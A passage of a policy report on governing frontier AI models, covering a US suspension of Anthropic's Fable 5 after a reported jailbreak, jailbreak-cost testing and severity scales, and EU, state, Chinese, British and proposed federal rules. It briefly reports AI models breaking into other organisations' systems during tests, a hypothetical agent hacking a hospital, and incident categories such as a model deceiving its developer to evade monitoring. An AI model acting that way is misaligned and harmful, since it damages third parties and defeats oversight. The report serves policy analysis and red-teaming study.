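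Outsiders found the same strength in July. The nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as hacking or biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200 on each. However, it probably tested Fable 5 with the classifier that Anthropic added after the order, and a search based on known techniques can miss new ones.

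Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. A senior administration official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, which had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the affair a misunderstanding and says that the government gave the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter didn't explain the specific concern.

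Too little information is public to judge who handled the warning badly. The official's complaint could be a legitimate reason to act, because a government that can't repair a model itself has to trust the developer to do it. But if that was the reason, officials should have told Anthropic what it had failed to do and when it was due. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

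There was also no settled way to pass on such a warning. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers who find jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable channel for telling developers. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

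### The price of getting Fable 5 back

The classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back online almost always blocks the reported technique, but it also flags more of programmers' harmless requests. It passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about that, the new classifier probably did more to reassure officials than to hinder attackers.

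Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** agencies can test models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their guardrails, before broad release. Anthropic's staff will help them.
- **Information:** Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards so that they can test them.
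- **Research:** it will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **Common standards:** it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The government thus gained influence over models Anthropic had not yet built, although its order concerned one weakness in two models.

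Most of the commitments are sensible, and some continued work Anthropic was already doing. But the company made them while its best product was off the market, and other developers did not have to make the same commitments.

### How to score a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

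The scale has four criteria, which two hypothetical cases illustrate. In the first, a researcher finds an odd phrasing that gets a model to point out one flaw in an old shopping website's software. Free scanning tools already detect the flaw, and the researcher tells only the developer. In the second, somebody posts a prompt on a public forum that makes the model write working attacks on many kinds of software. The prompt works the first time, even for people with little experience of AI, and the attacks could save experts weeks of work.

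| Criterion | What raises the score | Shopping website flaw | Public attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than with existing tools | 0, because free tools find the flaw | 4, because it greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and tasks | Not needed | Top score |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Not needed | Top score |
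| Discoverability | Attackers can easily get hold of the technique | Not needed | Top score, because it is public |
| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a serious unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. The CJS-4 result for the public prompt matches one of Anthropic's examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that example as a widely shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks.

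Capability gain depends on what other tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been valuable to attackers, but every scanner can now detect it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Measuring the extra danger in this way is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic. If its tests were right, the bypass that led to the loss of Fable 5 would be rated CJS-0. One careless developer could also make everyone else's failures look minor. If an attacker can get the same help from a weakly guarded model that costs $58 to break, a jailbreak of Fable 5 may add little danger and score low.

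*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the draft with CVSS, the standard scale for flaws in software. Security teams learned over two decades that a severity score alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. The same jailbreak matters much more in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that a body such as CoSAI or OWASP, a software security organisation, should maintain it.

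That hasn't happened. In November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The framework scores four components from 0 to 3 and again gives capability gain the most weight. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the framework yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

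A common scale would have made the argument between Anthropic and the Commerce Department more precise, but they would still have had to decide which score justifies taking a model away from its users.

### When a government should be able to stop a model

The case for letting governments stop a model starts with protecting the people an attack would harm, such as a hospital's patients. They have no contract with the developer, and the developer loses money whenever it withdraws a product. If the developer refuses to act, a government that can only test and advise cannot protect them. Turning off a model on a company's servers is also quick and reversible, while the harm from an attack on a hospital may be permanent.

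Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, agrees that the government needs such a power for extraordinary situations. He told MeriTalk that officials must take great care to keep "impulse and political favoritism" out of these decisions.

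One objection to recalls is that, in Anthropic's view, no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so treating one as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. A recall also takes a useful tool away from defenders, while attackers can turn to other models, including open-weight ones.

These objections are mostly about when to use the power and for how long. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials first estimate a 2% chance that a bypass unlocks everything a model can do, in which case attackers would cause $700 million of damage a day. The expected damage is $14 million a day, so a shutdown that costs $5 million a day is worthwhile. If tests then reduce the estimate to 0.2%, the expected damage falls to $1.4 million a day, and the model should go back online. A temporary stop can therefore be right even if the alarm turns out to be false, provided somebody checks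 quickly.

The strongest defence of what the government did in June is that only guardrails kept the public from Fable 5's hacking abilities, and researchers had got past one guardrail within days of the release. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could not have known immediately how far the researchers' technique went. They also worked with Anthropic throughout and lifted the controls after 18 days.

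Whether the government used its power fairly is a separate matter, and depends on four conditions.

The power should have a clear basis in statute. Congress did not clearly authorise the department to control remote access, and the department's earlier opinions suggested that it lacked this power. However, Congress wrote the 2018 act to cover emerging technologies essential to national security, and a model that is exceptionally good at hacking plausibly qualifies. Nationality was also a poor test of danger, since an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. Congress could set more suitable terms, and several bills now before it would let the government block dangerous models.

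Developers should know in advance what test a model has to pass, but Anthropic had no such test to prepare for. The government reportedly approved Fable 5 for release and then objected to it three days later, without publishing a standard for either decision. Officials had good reason to keep the bypass secret, but they could have given Anthropic a written account in confidence and told the public what level of danger justifies a recall.

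The government should treat similar models similarly. It can fairly say that Fable 5 was a special case, because a serious jailbreak of a stronger model would be worse than one of GPT-5.5 or Haiku 4.5. But the evidence in Amazon's report concerned flaws that weaker models on the market could also find. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not its only target, but it threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties rather than making a request.

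The order also came while the administration was fighting Anthropic over military contracts. Two courts later disagreed about whether officials had retaliated against the company in that dispute. There is no direct evidence that the dispute led to the order against Fable 5, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

The developer and its customers should be able to appeal to an independent body. Anthropic got the controls lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed them. That approach favours companies with the staff and money to send people to Washington every day. Legion, a much smaller company, went to court but had no ruling when the order ended. Foreign users had even less say, and some European lawmakers called the American power over the models a "kill switch".

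The case does poorly on published tests and appeal, and only somewhat better on statute and equal treatment. The first few days of the shutdown are defensible, because officials had a credible warning about a very capable model. The remaining two weeks are harder to justify on the public evidence. A better law might let the government stop a model for a few days if it gives the developer written reasons. To extend the stop, the government would have to run the same test on comparable models and persuade a judge with access to the classified evidence. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic was saying that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported, and CAISI could probably have checked that claim within the first week.

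## Duties already set by law

No American law on AI gave the Commerce Department the power to stop Fable 5, so it relied on export controls. Officials in the European Union have had such a power since 2 August 2026, and Chinese regulators can block a model before it reaches the public. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mainly require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

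### Six kinds of duty

| Duty | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Developers write one for officials and publish a summary where needed | Yes | No |
| Test the model | Yes | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Yes |
| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Mainly illegal content |
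| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, under general EU law | In California and Illinois | No specific duty |
| Accept inspection | Yes | Not by officials, though Illinois requires a yearly private audit from 2028 | Yes |
| Get approval before release | No | No | In effect, for services open to the public |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the many similarities between the European and American laws to the companies, academics and campaigners who took part in several of the debates between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then chaired the European working group on reducing technical risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a rule that none of the three later state laws includes.

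### The EU's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it against them until August 2026. These developers must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

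Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test those models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attackers. Releasing a systemic-risk model's weights doesn't exempt it from these duties (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026), so they can apply to Chinese open-weight models as well as American closed ones.

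The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed this threshold or will cross it, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This power will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

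The American state laws start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted three models above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those estimates, the EU's rules apply to about six times as many models as the state laws do. Both counts are probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they have used.

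### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the four extra duties only in broad terms. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, as did Amazon, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act.

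The chapter on safety and security follows much the same steps as a company's own safety framework. A signatory decides in advance how it will assess dangers such as weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and how much risk it will accept. Before release, it compares the model's remaining risk with that level. It then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers still choose how much risk is acceptable, but European officials see their reasoning and can reject it.

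Signatories must also use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to another already considered safe enough, or they can't find suitable experts. Companies complained that this requirement went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could be broad, since there are still few qualified assessors.

The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. One reason to report a breach sooner than a death is that an attack may still be spreading when the developer discovers it, and an early warning could protect other victims.

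### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if the dialogues aren't enough.

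A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Act is therefore a much clearer legal basis for a recall than export controls were for Fable 5. But it doesn't specify how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, so a developer in Anthropic's position might still not know what standard it had failed to meet.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies.

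OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about security tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

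It isn't clear whether the Act covers those break-ins. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts doubt the Act applies because of this exemption. But a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's new powers may not cover an unreleased model that attacks a European company, even though unreleased models took part in the most worrying incidents of 2026.

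There is no public sign that the Commission has found a breach or fined a developer, but it has made it easier for others to report problems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws cover anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

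The states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

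SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

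SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This fills part of a gap in Executive Order 14409, whose review is tied to a model's release. But the office receives only the developer's summary, and the law gives it no power to test the model or forbid its use.

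A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

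In all three states, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary deadlines and several other terms differ from state to state.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
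| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
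| Whistleblowers | Protected | Not covered by this law | Protected |

These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a penalty if it doesn't. Large developers could owe more in total than the amounts in the table, because the laws don't clearly limit how many violations a state can pursue for a single day, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

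California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling officials or senior colleagues about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

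Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement does not cover the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the company's unpaid share of the new office's costs. The office's rulemaking power may matter more, because the office can consider further reporting requirements without a new law.

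Illinois requires an outside audit, which California and New York both considered and dropped. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from relying on developers' own accounts to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

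The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in OpenAI's federal blueprint. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, rather than whether the model is safe.

### One break-in under two laws

Suppose a California company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Osprey, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and releases it in California and the EU. Before releasing Osprey, the company sends the AI Office a full report on the model's risks and publishes a summary of the report for California.

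A customer then uses Osprey as an agent to maintain its computer systems. Osprey breaks into the network of a hospital group with sites in France and California, and the group's appointment system is down for two days. Nobody is hurt, but repairs cost $40 million. The developer learns of the attack on 2 March.

In the EU this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so under the Code the developer must report it by 7 March. If the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would be 4 March. The AI Office could ask for the developer's records, test Osprey and require a repair.

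In California the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack, because the damage is far below $1 billion, nobody was hurt, and Osprey didn't deceive its developer. If a cancelled appointment had led to a patient's injury, the developer might have had to report it by 17 March, but only if the break-in counted as a loss of control, a term SB 53 doesn't define. New York and Illinois would require that report by 5 March, but they define an incident the same way as California, so their shorter deadline makes no difference if nobody is hurt.

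The penalties differ even more. If the developer had promised in its framework to monitor agents like this one but hadn't done so, California's attorney general could sue it over that violation for up to $1 million, which the company earns in about 26 minutes. If the failure also broke the AI Act, the Commission could fine the company up to $600 million.

If Osprey had instead broken into the hospitals during a test before its release, the Commission's powers would be in doubt. SB 53 does apply to development and internal use, but the developer would have to report the break-in only if the harm was serious enough. The law also didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to incidents in training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to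 strengthen its AI safety laws*). This extension would help most if the state also required reports of incidents that hurt nobody.

### China's approval and Britain's consent

In China, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required this since 15 August 2023. In practice, registration works as approval because officials can test the model and delay its launch. They can also inspect and suspend a service after launch. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

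Official guidance from 2024 describes the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as content that threatens the state, discriminates or invades privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

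These standards are clearer than any that a Western government has published for a frontier model. But a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which would be far too many if they were instructions for a biological weapon. The test is designed mainly to control what a chatbot tells the public, and it reveals little about whether an agent could attack a network. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a dangerous model internally without this assessment.

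Britain has no law on frontier models, although its AISI is one of the best government testers. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

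On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike a British law, a G20 agreement could include both the United States and China. But it would need the consent of governments that disagree about how far to regulate AI, and it may produce only principles. A British law could meanwhile require developers to give AISI access to a model before they sell it in Britain. Britain had no such law when AISI lost early access to an Anthropic model in September, so it could rely only on persuasion.

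| Jurisdiction | Who assesses a model | Who sees the results | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | The Commission |
| California | The developer | The public gets summaries; the state gets summaries about internal use | Nobody under SB 53 |
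| New York | The developer | The public gets summaries; the state gets summaries about internal use | Nobody on safety grounds under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois | The developer, with an auditor checking its compliance from 2028 | The public gets summaries and a redacted audit; the state also gets summaries about internal use | Nobody on safety grounds under the Act |
| China | The developer, then the Cyberspace Administration | The regulator; the public can see which services are registered | The Cyberspace Administration |
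| Britain | The developer, and AISI with the developer's consent | The developer and AISI, which decide what to publish | Nobody under a law on frontier models |

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the aim as building the evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development. A rule requiring particular tests might be out of date within months, while a developer can revise its framework as soon as a better test appears.

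Disclosure also adds little work for the largest developers, who were already doing most of what the laws require. CSIS cites researchers at Oxford who compared several companies' frameworks with the safety chapter of the EU's Code and found that they largely matched. But the laws make companies' commitments binding. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. In California, it can now face a penalty for ignoring the framework or misleading the public about it.

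The main objection to SB 53 is that it binds a company only to what the company has chosen to promise. If Osprey's developer had never promised to monitor agents, California would have had no broken promise to punish. The law can even discourage precise commitments, since a vague framework is harder to break. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures weren't ready. SB 53 required the company to publish the new policy and explain the change, but not to keep the old commitment.

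Disclosure had some value in that case, because Anthropic's critics could compare the two versions and challenge its reasons. But publicity does little to restrain companies that don't mind a bad reputation. The Illinois audit will make it harder to hide a broken promise, though an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with a weak framework. The EU's approach is stronger because officials can reject a developer's judgement, provided they have the staff and the will to do so.

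Some of the weakness was a political choice. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. In July 2025 legislators added a compulsory outside audit to the bill, then removed it before the final vote. The state now seems to accept that disclosure alone is not enough. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 California recommended legislation on safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

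Evidence about compliance is still limited. The Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's Code and are implementing it. Compliance is worse among other companies, since more than 30 had not published a summary of their training data a year after the duty began. Some of them may have had more time, because the Act gives a transition period to models that were already on the market.

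AI companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B− for keeping these commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. The grades are weak evidence of how companies behave when they face a penalty, but they are a good reason not to rely on unenforceable promises.

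California has not yet published official figures on incidents. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. Even a total of zero would be weak evidence of safety, because a developer could have had several break-ins like Osprey's without having to report any of them.

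## Proposals for a US regulator and for developer liability

The United States has no federal law written for frontier models, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One would also make developers pay for some of the harm their models cause.

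The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Those majorities improve the chances of a law, but President Trump opposes further regulation, and Democrats alone would fall well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto.

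### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, as the state laws do, and gives larger developers more duties. The amounts in the table cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
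|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor |

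Because this bill counts spending, it would cover companies that train powerful models before they sell much. A start-up that had spent $3 billion and earned $100 million would be a large developer under the bill, but it would escape most of the duties in the state laws, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. The bill would also require a developer to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, though it doesn't define loss of control.

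A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules and license the assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. The yearly auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework. The licensed assessor would have the harder job of judging whether, given the framework and the developer's other precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

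The developer would choose its assessor, but the assessor would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The under secretary could revoke an assessor's licence if the models it had approved proved unsafe. The risk of losing a licence would give assessors a reason to be strict that today's private evaluators lack.

If an assessor finds a serious weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The assessor then has a week to decide whether that plan is enough, and the developer must send the under secretary a report within 30 days of receiving the original findings. A developer that doesn't respond can owe up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no express penalty for leaving the weakness unrepaired, although the under secretary's rules might require repairs in some cases. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed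 assessors and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### How the FRONTIER Act would suspend a model

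The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. The Secretary can start with a provisional order of at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it after making new findings. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

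This procedure would have improved on the government's handling of Fable 5. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and either give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first or explain in writing why there was no time. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary might still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence.

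The appeal process is the weak point, because the same Secretary would issue the order and decide the result of the hearing, and no court could review a provisional order before it became final, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this process they would have ended before a judge could examine the evidence. A short period without court review is reasonable in an emergency, but 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its main product.

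Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revision would let states keep stronger laws, and that its full text was still unpublished a week later. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

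### Approval before release, or inspectors inside the company

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release.

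| Proposal | Who does the assessing | Is approval needed before release? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private assessors | No | Overridden in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent assessors | No | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent assessors | Yes | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | Kept |

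When a regulator is slow, a licence requirement makes the developer wait, whereas a power to block lets the release go ahead unless an official acts in time. A licence protects the public better when the regulator is overworked, but it puts pressure on the regulator to approve models it has barely examined. Khan similarly argued that the assessment required under OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

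Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their pay, and they would see models during internal use, a period the current federal review largely misses. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views.

The SAFE draft goes furthest in limiting the speed of development. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to development, and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

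A limit on inputs might, for instance, bar a company from using more than twice as much computing power as in its last training run until evaluators have tested the model from that run. Compliance is fairly easy to check, but a better training method could still produce a large jump in ability. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but a company may not know that it has exceeded the limit until the model exists. Either limit would slow only companies subject to American law, so foreign rivals could catch up.

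Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would start in September 2028. That is a long wait when new models have been overtaking AISI's hardest tests within months. Careful standards take time to write, but the government could start placing evaluators in companies in the meantime.

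### Narrower bills and an industry watchdog

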